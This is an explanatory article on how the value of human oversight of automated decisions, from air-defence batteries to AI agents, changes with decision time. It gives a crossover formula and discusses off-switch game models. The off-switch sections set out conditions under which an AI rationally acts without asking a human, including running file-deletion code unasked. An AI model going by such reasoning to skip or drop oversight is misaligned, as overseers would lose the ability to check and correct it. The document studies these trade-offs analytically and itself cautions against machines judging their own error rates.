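# How the value of human oversight changes as the time for a decision shrinks

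## What human oversight is, and what it means to run out of time

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does or to reverse it. Lawmakers increasingly require it, as the European Union's AI Act does for AI systems it classes as high-risk. But supervision takes time, and some decisions must be made before a person can review them. If a machine can decide in a second and a person needs a minute, it is unclear how much the person's approval is worth.

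Taking a minute to get human approval does almost no harm when the decision can wait until tomorrow, and it may catch a serious mistake. If the decision has to come within ten seconds, the approval either arrives too late or comes from someone who has barely looked. The available time is the time between the first usable signal and the last moment at which acting still helps. Between these two cases there may be a crossover point, an available time at which oversight adds nothing on average and below which it does harm.

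### In the loop, on the loop, and full automation

An air-defence battery that fires interceptor missiles can illustrate the main ways of arranging oversight. Its radar detects an object. Its computer classifies the object as an incoming missile and works out where an interceptor could meet it. What happens next depends on the role the designers or commanders have given the human overseer.

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. For example, the computer recommends launching an interceptor, and an operator must authorise the launch. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time, so the computer begins the launch while the operator watches and can call it off. Under full automation, which many writers call "human out of the loop", the computer launches the interceptor and nobody can intervene.

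Real systems use these arrangements, and some can switch between them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, describes two of its modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) describes a similar choice of modes as typical of air-defence systems. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) found that at least 30 countries had defences with a supervised autonomous mode, for attacks that leave too little time for a human to respond. The person on the loop in such a system can shut it down if it malfunctions, but may have no chance to judge an individual shot.

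The arrangements also differ in what happens by default if no person answers in time. With a human in the loop, the interceptor stays put, so a slow operator may let a real missile through. With a human on the loop, the interceptor launches, so a slow operator may let the battery shoot at a friendly aircraft.

The idea that automation comes in degrees is older than the weapons debate. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. At the low levels, the computer does little more than set out options. Around the middle, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it picks an action and tells the person early enough for them to stop it. At the top, it does the whole job and may not tell the person. "In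 the loop" and "on the loop" correspond to the two middle levels, respectively. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the list was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the list gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

The US Department of Defense makes similar distinctions under other names. Its Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to a human in, on and out of the loop, respectively. The directive's wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

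One difficulty with the loop vocabulary is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where the loop is drawn. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A human is in the loop when a pilot decides to launch it, but not when the missile then guides itself to the target. Scharre and Horowitz argue more generally that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. For the interceptor battery, the relevant task here is deciding whether to engage one particular object.

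The other difficulty is that the labels describe what a person is permitted to do, and indicate little about what the person manages to do. Permission can be a matter of policy alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In the field, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to make the final call on each target, which is more than the design requires. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) raises the opposite concern, and counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, would drop the loop terms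 for these weapons altogether, because they falsely imply that somebody is watching continuously. The terms are still useful for specifying who has to act and by when, but they do not establish that the person had time to act well.

### Where the time goes

A person responds by noticing that something needs attention, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, and acting. Hawley divides a Patriot engagement into similar steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The radar detects and classifies an object while people add outside information about what it is and whose it is. They then work out whether it is hostile and a valid target under the rules of engagement. The last two steps are deciding whether to fire and firing.

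The person can affect the outcome only if the four parts together fit inside the available time. Suppose the battery has 40 seconds between the first radar signal and the last moment a launch would still work. An operator who takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to understand it, 10 to decide and 3 to press the control needs 38 seconds and just makes it. If a faster missile leaves only 25 seconds, the same operator is 13 seconds short.

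The last useful moment to stop an action can sometimes come later than the last useful moment to approve it. Approval has to come while the interceptor still has a chance of hitting its target, but a Patriot operator can abort a missile that is already in flight. If the operator is far from the system, network delays reduce the available time, a risk that the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* raises for remote supervision.

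An operator who is 13 seconds short can fail in two ways. They can work at the usual pace and answer late, after the default action has already taken effect. Or they can answer on time by skipping something, and the easiest part to skip is understanding. The second failure is harder to spot from outside, because the records will show a human approval for every launch.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to describe both failures. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only with four things:

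- causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

An operator who acts too late has lost causal power, because pressing the button no longer changes anything, while a hurried operator still has causal power but has lost epistemic access. Self-control matters most for noticing a problem. Sterz and colleagues imagine somebody overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which adds seconds before they begin to respond.

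Time is necessary for good oversight but does not guarantee it. Hawley concluded from Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode its commanders have chosen. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation puts more emphasis on time. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that the operator does not become a rubber stamp. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defensive systems. Those exemptions make sense, because a compulsory wait uses up available time just as a slow operator does, but they also remove the protection where operators are most hurried. In the worked example above, five seconds would only be enough to notice the alert.

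The time available for a decision varies enormously between activities. The table gives rough orders of magnitude, and individual cases can fall well outside them. The last column shows how many one-minute human reviews would fit in that time.

| Setting | Available time | One-minute reviews that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess, choosing a move | Days | Thousands |
| Nuclear reactor, responding to a fault | Tens of minutes | Tens |
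| Nuclear missile warning, judging whether it is real | Minutes | A few |
| Air defence, engaging or holding fire | Seconds to a minute | One at most |
| Car, taking back control from the automation | Seconds | None |
| Market trading, placing or cancelling an order | Milliseconds | None |

The one-minute review is only a reference point. A driver already watching the road can brake in far less than a minute, while a chess player may want an hour. Times also vary within a row. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds in one 2003 Patriot engagement, in which the battery shot down a British Tornado jet. It describes the operator, who was nominally in control, as having functioned as a witness.

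### What to compare oversight with

An overseer can have time to respond and still improve nothing. Finding out whether the response helps requires the right comparison, and people often mix up three of them.

Suppose an operator working alone, a computer working alone, and the two working together each classify the same 1,000 radar tracks. When they work together, the operator can override the computer. The operator alone classifies 900 tracks correctly, the computer alone 950, and the pair 930.

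| Comparison | Result in the example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Person against machine | Machine better by 50 | Which to use if only one can do the job |
| Pair against person alone | Pair better by 30 | Whether to give the person a machine |
| Pair against machine alone | Pair worse by 20 | Whether to give the machine an overseer |

Oversight adds value only if the operator and machine together score higher than the machine alone. The machine's unsupervised score, 950 here, is the machine-alone baseline. If the pair scores 930, the operator must have made more wrong overrides (changing a machine decision that was right) than correct overrides (changing one that was wrong). A manager who compared the pair only with the unaided operator would see an improvement of 30 and might credit it to teamwork.

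A contest between person and machine is also misleading, because an overseer can help without being better overall. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) observes that keeping people in the loop assumes they decide better than AI, which is not always true. Even so, the operator who scores 900 alone could lift the pair to 970 by recognising a few kinds of track that the computer gets wrong and leaving the rest to it. This depends on whether the person's knowledge covers the machine's mistakes and whether the person can tell when to use it.

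People often hope that a human and a machine together will do better than either alone. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight find little evidence that this happens reliably. Some overseers accept faulty outputs, a tendency researchers call automation bias, and others override accurate ones. In other documented cases, operators caught a machine's errors. Sterz and colleagues judge the research as a whole to be mixed. They also find it ironic that developers often build a system to outperform human experts and then appoint those same experts to supervise it.

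*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which performance on a simulated control task was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated the options together than when either generated them alone. This is a reason for caution about shared work in general more than evidence about oversight, because generating options together is a different job from approving or stopping a choice already made.

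Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a short list that very probably contains the right answer. If the list has one entry, the machine acts alone; if it has several, a person picks. For certain tasks, people are more accurate when they have to choose from the list than when they choose freely. This is a good reason to give people the list, but it doesn't show how accurate the machine would have been if it had made the choice itself.

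Real operations often lack a machine-alone baseline because nobody records what the machine would have done. Where an operator approves or overrides a recommendation, an organisation can log the recommendation before the operator acts on it and score it later. Counting correct answers is also a simplification, because it treats all errors as equal. For an air-defence crew, shooting down a friendly aircraft and missing an incoming missile are both errors, but there is no reason to think they are equally bad.

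### Accuracy and accountability

Organisations also want a person in the loop for reasons other than better decisions, such as having somebody who is accountable for what happened. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, cites IBM's statement that such arrangements help ensure "that an actual person is accountable" for an AI system's actions. Lack of accountability is also one of Human Rights Watch's arguments for banning fully autonomous weapons. It argues that if such a weapon killed unlawfully, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody could punish the machine.

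Another reason for human oversight is legitimacy, since the people affected by some decisions may accept them only if a person takes part. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits solely automated decisions about individuals, and a machine's greater accuracy does not by itself lift the limit.

Accountability is a separate matter from whether oversight improves outcomes, and the two can conflict. A hospital or an army might knowingly accept a few more errors to have a person answer for each decision. That can be a defensible choice, but only a comparison with the machine working alone can show how many extra errors it causes. The case for accountability can hold even if the overseer makes results slightly worse, but it is not evidence that the overseer prevents errors.

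A shortage of time also weakens accountability. According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An operator who had four seconds to approve a launch may not have known enough to be responsible for it, even though the operator's name is on the record. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls the result "scapegoating", where the law blames a person for failures that were often outside their control.

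One response is to place responsibility earlier in the process. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but does not require a human in the loop. A commander can satisfy the policy by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. This is a form of pre-authorisation, in which a human decides in advance what a machine may do without further approval. The accountable person has time to think, but there may be nobody able to intervene when the weapon fires.

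## A model of when oversight helps and when it harms

Human oversight improves on the machine acting alone when the errors a person fixes would do more harm than the errors the person introduces. Both kinds of error depend on how long the person has to look. A short formula can combine them with the machine's error rate and the stakes to show whether there is a crossover point between helping and harming, and where it lies.

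The approach has a precedent in human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The criterion depends on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and how often failures happen. The formula below uses similar quantities to compare a machine that has an overseer with the same machine working alone.

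### The value of an overseer

Suppose a machine chooses between two options, such as engaging an object or holding fire, and chooses wrongly with probability m. A person then has t seconds to look at the decision and may change it. Five more quantities complete the model:

- c(t), the probability of a correct override when the machine is wrong;
- w(t), the probability of a wrong override when the machine is right;
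- G, the gain from a correct override;
- H, the loss from a wrong override;
- K(t), the cost of waiting t seconds for the person.

The machine is wrong and the person corrects it with probability m·c(t), which gains G. The machine is right and the person overrules it with probability (1 − m)·w(t), which loses H. In all other cases the person leaves the decision alone, so the outcome is the same as it would have been without an overseer. The average value of oversight per decision is therefore:

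V(t) = m·c(t)·G − (1 − m)·w(t)·H − K(t)

Oversight helps when V(t) is positive and harms when it is negative. The crossover point is where V(t) = 0.

The air-defence computer in the earlier example classified 950 of 1,000 radar tracks correctly, and adding an operator reduced that to 930. The operator could have produced that result by fixing 30 of the computer's 50 errors and spoiling 50 of its 950 correct answers. Then c is 0.6 and w is about 0.053. If fixing an error and spoiling a correct answer matter equally and delay does no harm, V is 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.053, or about −0.02, a net loss of 20 correct classifications per 1,000 tracks. Such an operator fixes more than half of the computer's errors and spoils only about one correct answer in nineteen, but still makes the results worse.

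The reason is that a fairly accurate machine gives its overseer many more chances to make a wrong override than a correct one. If K = 0, oversight helps when m·c·G is greater than (1 − m)·w·H. Dividing both sides by m·w·G gives the crossover condition:

c/w > ((1 − m)/m) · (H/G)

The left side measures how well the person tells the machine's errors from its correct decisions. A ratio of 9 means the person is nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The right side is the ratio required for oversight to help. If G = H, the required ratio is 9 for a machine that errs 10% of the time and 99 for one that errs 1% of the time.

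An overseer can meet this condition without catching many errors, by rarely overruling correct decisions. Suppose the machine errs 1% of the time and the stakes are equal. An overseer who catches 30% of the errors and overrules one correct decision in 1,000 has a ratio of 300 and improves the results. An overseer who catches 90% of the errors but overrules one correct decision in 50 has a ratio of 45 and makes them worse.

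The effect of oversight also depends on whether the person reviews the machine's decision or replaces it. Someone who ignores the machine and decides afresh, with the same error rate r in both directions, has c = 1 − r and w = r. With equal stakes, the condition then reduces to r < m, so this person helps only if they are more accurate than the machine. A selective reviewer can help without being more accurate than the machine.

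### A worked example

To find a crossover point, the model needs curves for c and w. The following ones are purely illustrative, with t in seconds:

c(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−t/60))

w(t) = 0.01 + 0.19e^(−t/60)

With no time, this person catches none of the machine's errors and overrules 20% of its correct decisions. As time increases, the share of errors caught rises towards 90% and the share of correct decisions overruled falls towards 1%. About 63% of each change happens in the first minute. The table assumes that G = H and K = 0. Its last three columns show the net number of decisions that the person improves per 1,000, for machines with different error rates.

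| Time | c | w | c/w | m = 10% | m = 2% | m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.8 | −140 | −165 | −168 |
| 30 seconds | 0.35 | 0.13 | 2.8 | −77 | −116 | −120 |
| 1 minute | 0.57 | 0.08 | 7.1 | −15 | −67 | −73 |
| 2 minutes | 0.78 | 0.04 | 22 | +46 | −19 | −28 |
| 5 minutes | 0.89 | 0.01 | 79 | +79 | +7 | −2 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +81 | +8 | −1 |

At m = 10%, the crossover comes where 0.1 × c = 0.9 × w, or c/w = 9. Substituting the two curves gives e^(−t/60) ≈ 0.31, so t is about 70 seconds. At m = 2%, the required c/w rises to 49, and the same person needs about 193 seconds to reach it.

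At m = 1%, there is no crossover. The required ratio is 99, but this person's ratio never exceeds 90, however long the review lasts, because they would overrule 1% of correct decisions even with unlimited time. If a machine's error rate is below about 1.1%, this overseer does more harm than good at any review length.

Unequal stakes can bring the crossover back. Suppose a correct override prevents an attack on an airliner, while a wrong one delays a launch that can still succeed. If G = 10H, the required ratio at m = 1% drops from 99 to 9.9, and the person helps when given more than about 75 seconds. If a wrong override is instead ten times as bad as a correct one is good, this person never helps, even when the machine errs 10% of the time.

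An organisation therefore needs to know more than the machine's accuracy to decide whether to keep an overseer. It also has to put a value on each kind of error, and people who agree about every probability in the model can still disagree about the values G and H.

### When free information can do harm

A person's judgement is extra information about a decision, so it may seem odd that it could make the decision worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free information before choosing never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

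Suppose a commander thinks an object is hostile with probability 0.7 and must fire or hold. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without more information, the best choice is to fire, with an expected value of 0.7. Suppose the commander then gets a free sensor that is right 80% of the time, whether the object is hostile or friendly. The best choice is now to fire after a "hostile" reading and hold after a "friendly" one, which makes the commander right 80% of the time and raises the expected value to 0.8.

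If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the object is probably still hostile even after a "friendly" reading. A rational commander will fire anyway and keep the original 0.7. The weak sensor neither helps nor harms, because the commander can disregard it.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the general proof step by step, and it works the same way. Let f(j, k) be the contribution to expected utility from choosing act j when the information turns out to be k. Choosing without looking means picking one act for every k, which yields at best max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Looking first allows a different act for each k, which yields Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the decision-maker can still pick the same act every time. It is strictly larger unless a single act is best for every k.

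Torsell lists several people who saw this before Good, including Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

The result depends on assumptions that hurried oversight can easily break. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states them. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the situation, as it does when Lou Costello, in a film Skyrms describes, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The decision-maker must also be certain of drawing the right conclusion from the information and then choosing the best act. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that someone who is unsure of drawing the right conclusion can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information.

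Oversight can therefore have a negative V only if there is a mistake, a delay or a rival's reaction. A mistake occurs when someone gives the information more weight than it deserves. If the commander always obeys the 60% sensor, the expected value falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Approval systems can build in this mistake, because an operator's override takes effect however unreliable it is. A perfectly rational decision-maker who received the operator's verdict only as advice could give very little weight to one formed in four seconds.

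Delay breaks the assumption that information is free, and K(t) represents the cost of delay in the formula. Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesian theorists that every apparent exception to Good's result involves a hidden cost of learning. On this view, the decision-maker should weigh the benefit of a better choice against that cost. A rival can also respond to somebody waiting for information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points to games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move.

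In some stranger exceptions, information harms a decision-maker who makes no mistake and has no rival. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would rather not learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Such cases depend on the decision-maker caring about not knowing, which seldom matters when somebody reviews a machine's decision.

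### The off-switch game

So far the machine has had no say in whether a person reviews its decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that does have a say. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human. It has in mind an action worth U to the human, but only the human knows whether U is positive or negative.

The robot has three options. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and then the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

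Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value given the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows the action exactly when it is beneficial. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so Δ is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the result that free information has non-negative value, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

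The robot's incentive to wait for the human weakens as the human becomes less rational. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 8, and waiting for a perfectly rational human has an expected value of 9. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth only 7, and a robot that cares about the human's interests should act without asking.

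This is the crossover condition again. A human who is wrong 10% of the time has c = 0.9 and w = 0.1, which gives the ratio of 9 that a 10% error rate requires. The match holds generally when the robot's alternative to waiting is to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human to have different error rates for good and bad actions. Subtracting the paper's expected value of acting from its expected value of waiting, as given in the proof of its main theorem, leaves m·c·G − (1 − m)·w·H. (The theorem as printed has one of the probabilities wrong.) This is the formula above without the term for the loss from waiting.

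Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human whose mistakes depend on the stakes. The probability of allowing the action is

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how irrational the human is. At β = 0 the human always chooses correctly, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. An action worth −10 gets through about once in 22,000 times if β = 1, but 27% of the time if β = 10. In the example above, the robot stops having a reason to defer when β passes about 4.6. If the action were good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, that would happen at about 2.2. The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the less irrationality it takes to remove its reason to ask.

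The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault in its driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

A capable adult with too little time may choose as badly as the toddler, whose limits are permanent. The game doesn't include time limits, so treating time pressure as a cause of irrationality is an interpretation, though it has support in related work. Wängberg and colleagues list being unable to process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading, among the reasons a human may decide wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a chess player who is short of time and may choose at random. In the theory of *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*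 (2020), a person with more time to deliberate is more likely to choose the better options.

There is some experimental support as well. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people puzzles that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, and fitted a model of limited rationality to their choices. The parameter for rationality rose with the time allowed, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. (They also call it β, but theirs is the inverse of the β above, so higher means more rational.)

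When time was short, Ortega and Stocker's participants fell back on the answers they had learned to expect rather than choosing purely at random. The effect of this on oversight would depend on the overseer's habit. An operator who usually approves will approve almost everything when hurried, so c and w both shrink and oversight becomes useless but fairly harmless. An operator who usually vetoes will make many wrong overrides. The worked example's curves fit the second operator better than the first.

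A lack of time can also leave a perfectly rational person uninformed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lack of information alone can be a reason for an AI not to defer. In one example, an AI assistant has a piece of code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, but only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

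| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, because running the older code loses at most 1. If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, the user could safely make every decision, but explaining takes time.

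These results all assume that the machine's estimate of its own error rate is realistic. An overconfident machine will drop oversight in cases where oversight would help. In the worked example, suppose a machine errs 10% of the time but estimates its error rate at 1%. With two minutes available, that estimate would imply that a reviewer reduces correct decisions by 28 per 1,000, when the reviewer would actually add 46. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, robots that used a single best estimate of the human's preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. Somebody other than the machine should therefore measure m before anyone uses the formula to justify removing a human reviewer.

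### What the model leaves out

The worked example has at most one crossover for each error rate because its c/w ratio rises steadily and waiting causes no loss. If waiting does cause a loss, there can be a second crossover at a longer time. Suppose m = 10% and each second of waiting loses one five-thousandth of G. The first crossover then moves from 70 to about 84 seconds. Oversight is most valuable at around 185 seconds, and beyond about 403 seconds the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the review. An organisation with ten minutes available should still stop the review after about three minutes.

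At very short times, the effect of oversight can also depend on whether the human is on the loop or in the loop. A person on the loop who has half a second can change nothing, so c, w and V are all close to zero. Harm begins only when the person has enough time to intervene but not enough to judge. With a human in the loop, every correct proposal to fire that goes unanswered counts as a wrong override, so very short times are the most harmful unless the machine's proposals are mostly wrong or wrongly firing is much worse than wrongly holding. Below about 12 seconds, the imagined person in the example is more likely to change a right decision than a wrong one, and the example's smooth curves don't fit either arrangement well.

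The value of oversight depends on the number of decisions as well as the time for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who approves or blocks the actions of AI agents and tires as more actions arrive. In the model, safety rises and then falls as the system refers a larger share of actions to the reviewer. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the model shows only that such a turning point is possible.

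The model also treats each decision as if nobody learned anything from it. In practice, an override can improve later decisions by the machine or the person. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a repeated game in which the human reacts to the machine's request one round late. The request can't help with the decision that prompted it, but it can still be worthwhile if the harm avoided in the next round, minus the burden of overseeing and discounted for the delay, exceeds the burden of asking. Oversight that looks harmful when each decision is judged alone may therefore do more good than harm over a long series.

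But repeatedly asking for permission also has drawbacks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the assumptions behind the off-switch game, notes that every request takes a person's time and effort while the machine waits. In its example, a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. The essay also argues that people make more mistakes when judging long and complicated plans, so replacing many small requests with one large one is not a simple fix.

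Finally, c is the probability of catching the errors the machine actually makes, which may be the ones people find hardest. If the same things mislead both, a person's general accuracy will overstate c. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

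The model was wrong on 76 of those 122 questions, so with equal stakes the c/w ratio needed to be only about 0.6. Sending people the cases where a machine is least sure is a good way to lower the required ratio. The participants were also more likely to reject wrong suggestions than right ones, but only 28.9% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer. With more than two options, c should count only the changes that end in a right answer, which makes the condition harder to meet than if c counted every rejection of a wrong suggestion.

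## How human accuracy depends on time

The worked example used invented curves for how often a reviewer corrects or spoils a machine's decisions. Psychologists and engineers have measured how accuracy changes with time, though mostly in people making their own decisions rather than reviewing a machine's. The tasks they studied range from laboratory judgements that take about a second to diagnosing nuclear reactor faults, which can take an hour.

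### Accumulating evidence

People make more mistakes when they have to answer faster, an effect psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The standard explanation for simple judgements is that the brain adds up noisy evidence. Suppose an operator must judge whether a radar track is hostile or friendly. Each glimpse of the screen favours the right answer slightly on average, but noise often makes a single glimpse favour the wrong one. The operator keeps a running total of this evidence and, when time runs out, picks the answer it favours.

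Over t seconds, the useful part of the total grows in proportion to t. The noise partly cancels out, so it grows only in proportion to √t. The ratio of the two is therefore d√t, where d is the ratio after one second. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of a right answer is:

accuracy = Φ(d√t)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With d = 0.25, the operator is right about 60% of the time after 1 second, 69% after 4, 84% after 16 and 98% after 64. Accuracy rises 10 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing in the first second, but only another 14 points in the last 48 seconds.

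The formula can also give a crossover point for an operator who decides afresh instead of reviewing the machine's answer. With equal stakes and a machine that errs 10% of the time, the operator needs about 26 seconds to match the machine's accuracy. Halving the signal strength, d, quadruples that time to about 105 seconds.

People without a fixed deadline can stop as soon as the evidence seems strong enough. In the model, they answer when the total reaches a threshold of either a or −a. If a is measured in units of the noise after one second, their accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−2ad)) and their average time is (a/d)·tanh(ad). With d = 0.25, a threshold that gives 90% accuracy takes 14 seconds on average, compared with 26 for a fixed deadline, because clear cases end early. If d is half as large and the threshold stays the same, the average time rises to about 18 seconds and accuracy falls to 75%.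 Slow decisions can therefore be less accurate than fast ones, even though more time would improve both.

Real tasks depart from the formula in several ways. The operator has to notice the alert and read the screen before any evidence accumulates, so accuracy starts to rise later than the formula predicts. The signal may also change over time, as when an approaching aircraft becomes easier to identify.

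Another departure is that accuracy often levels off below 100%. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, first published in 1978, allows for this by letting the strength of the signal vary from case to case. If d has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, accuracy after 64 seconds is 90% instead of 98%, and it never exceeds about 95%. In the other 5% or so of cases, the evidence is misleading, as when a friendly aircraft happens to fly like a hostile one, and looking longer only makes the operator more confident in the mistake.

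Diagnosis adds a further difficulty, because the person has to think of the right explanation before any evidence can count in its favour.

### Chess players under time pressure

Chess is useful for studying harder decisions because players choose moves against a clock and computers can score their moves. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games. Playing rapid games blindfold, without sight of the board, didn't make blunders noticeably more frequent. Chabris and Hearst concluded that calculating ahead matters more to expert play than theories based on recognising familiar patterns imply.

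Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, which left him little time to look ahead. His rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet replied that Chabris and Hearst's results could also support the pattern-recognition view.

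The two findings are compatible if grandmasters get most of their strength from recognition and use calculation to remove some of the remaining errors. Those errors matter a lot for oversight because a good machine already gets the routine cases right.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) measured how often chess players blundered as their time ran out. They used online games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. They looked only at positions with at most six pieces, because computers have solved these completely, whereas a chess program's evaluation of other positions can be wrong. A move counted as a blunder if it threw away a certain win or a certain draw. The blunder rate rose sharply as a player's clock approached zero, but it was almost flat when more than about ten seconds remained.

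The clock showed the time left for the rest of the game, so even a player with a minute left would have to move quickly. The results therefore don't establish that ten seconds is enough to think about a chess move. The games were also all too fast to show what several minutes of thought would have achieved.

The difficulty of the position mattered more than the clock. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that were blunders, b. Players of similar skill blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions where b was 0.2 higher. The blunder rate roughly followed this formula:

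blunder rate = b / (b + k(1 − b))

Here k is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. It was about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for elite tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%. Extra time reduced errors by a smaller proportion in the more dangerous positions. A reviewer is therefore likely to have different crossover points for easy and hard cases, and an average across both could be badly wrong for either.

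Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even compared with others in the same position. Under the accumulation model, this may be because someone who finds a position confusing both thinks for longer and is more likely to be wrong. So if an organisation finds more mistakes among its longest reviews, it doesn't follow that shortening them would help.

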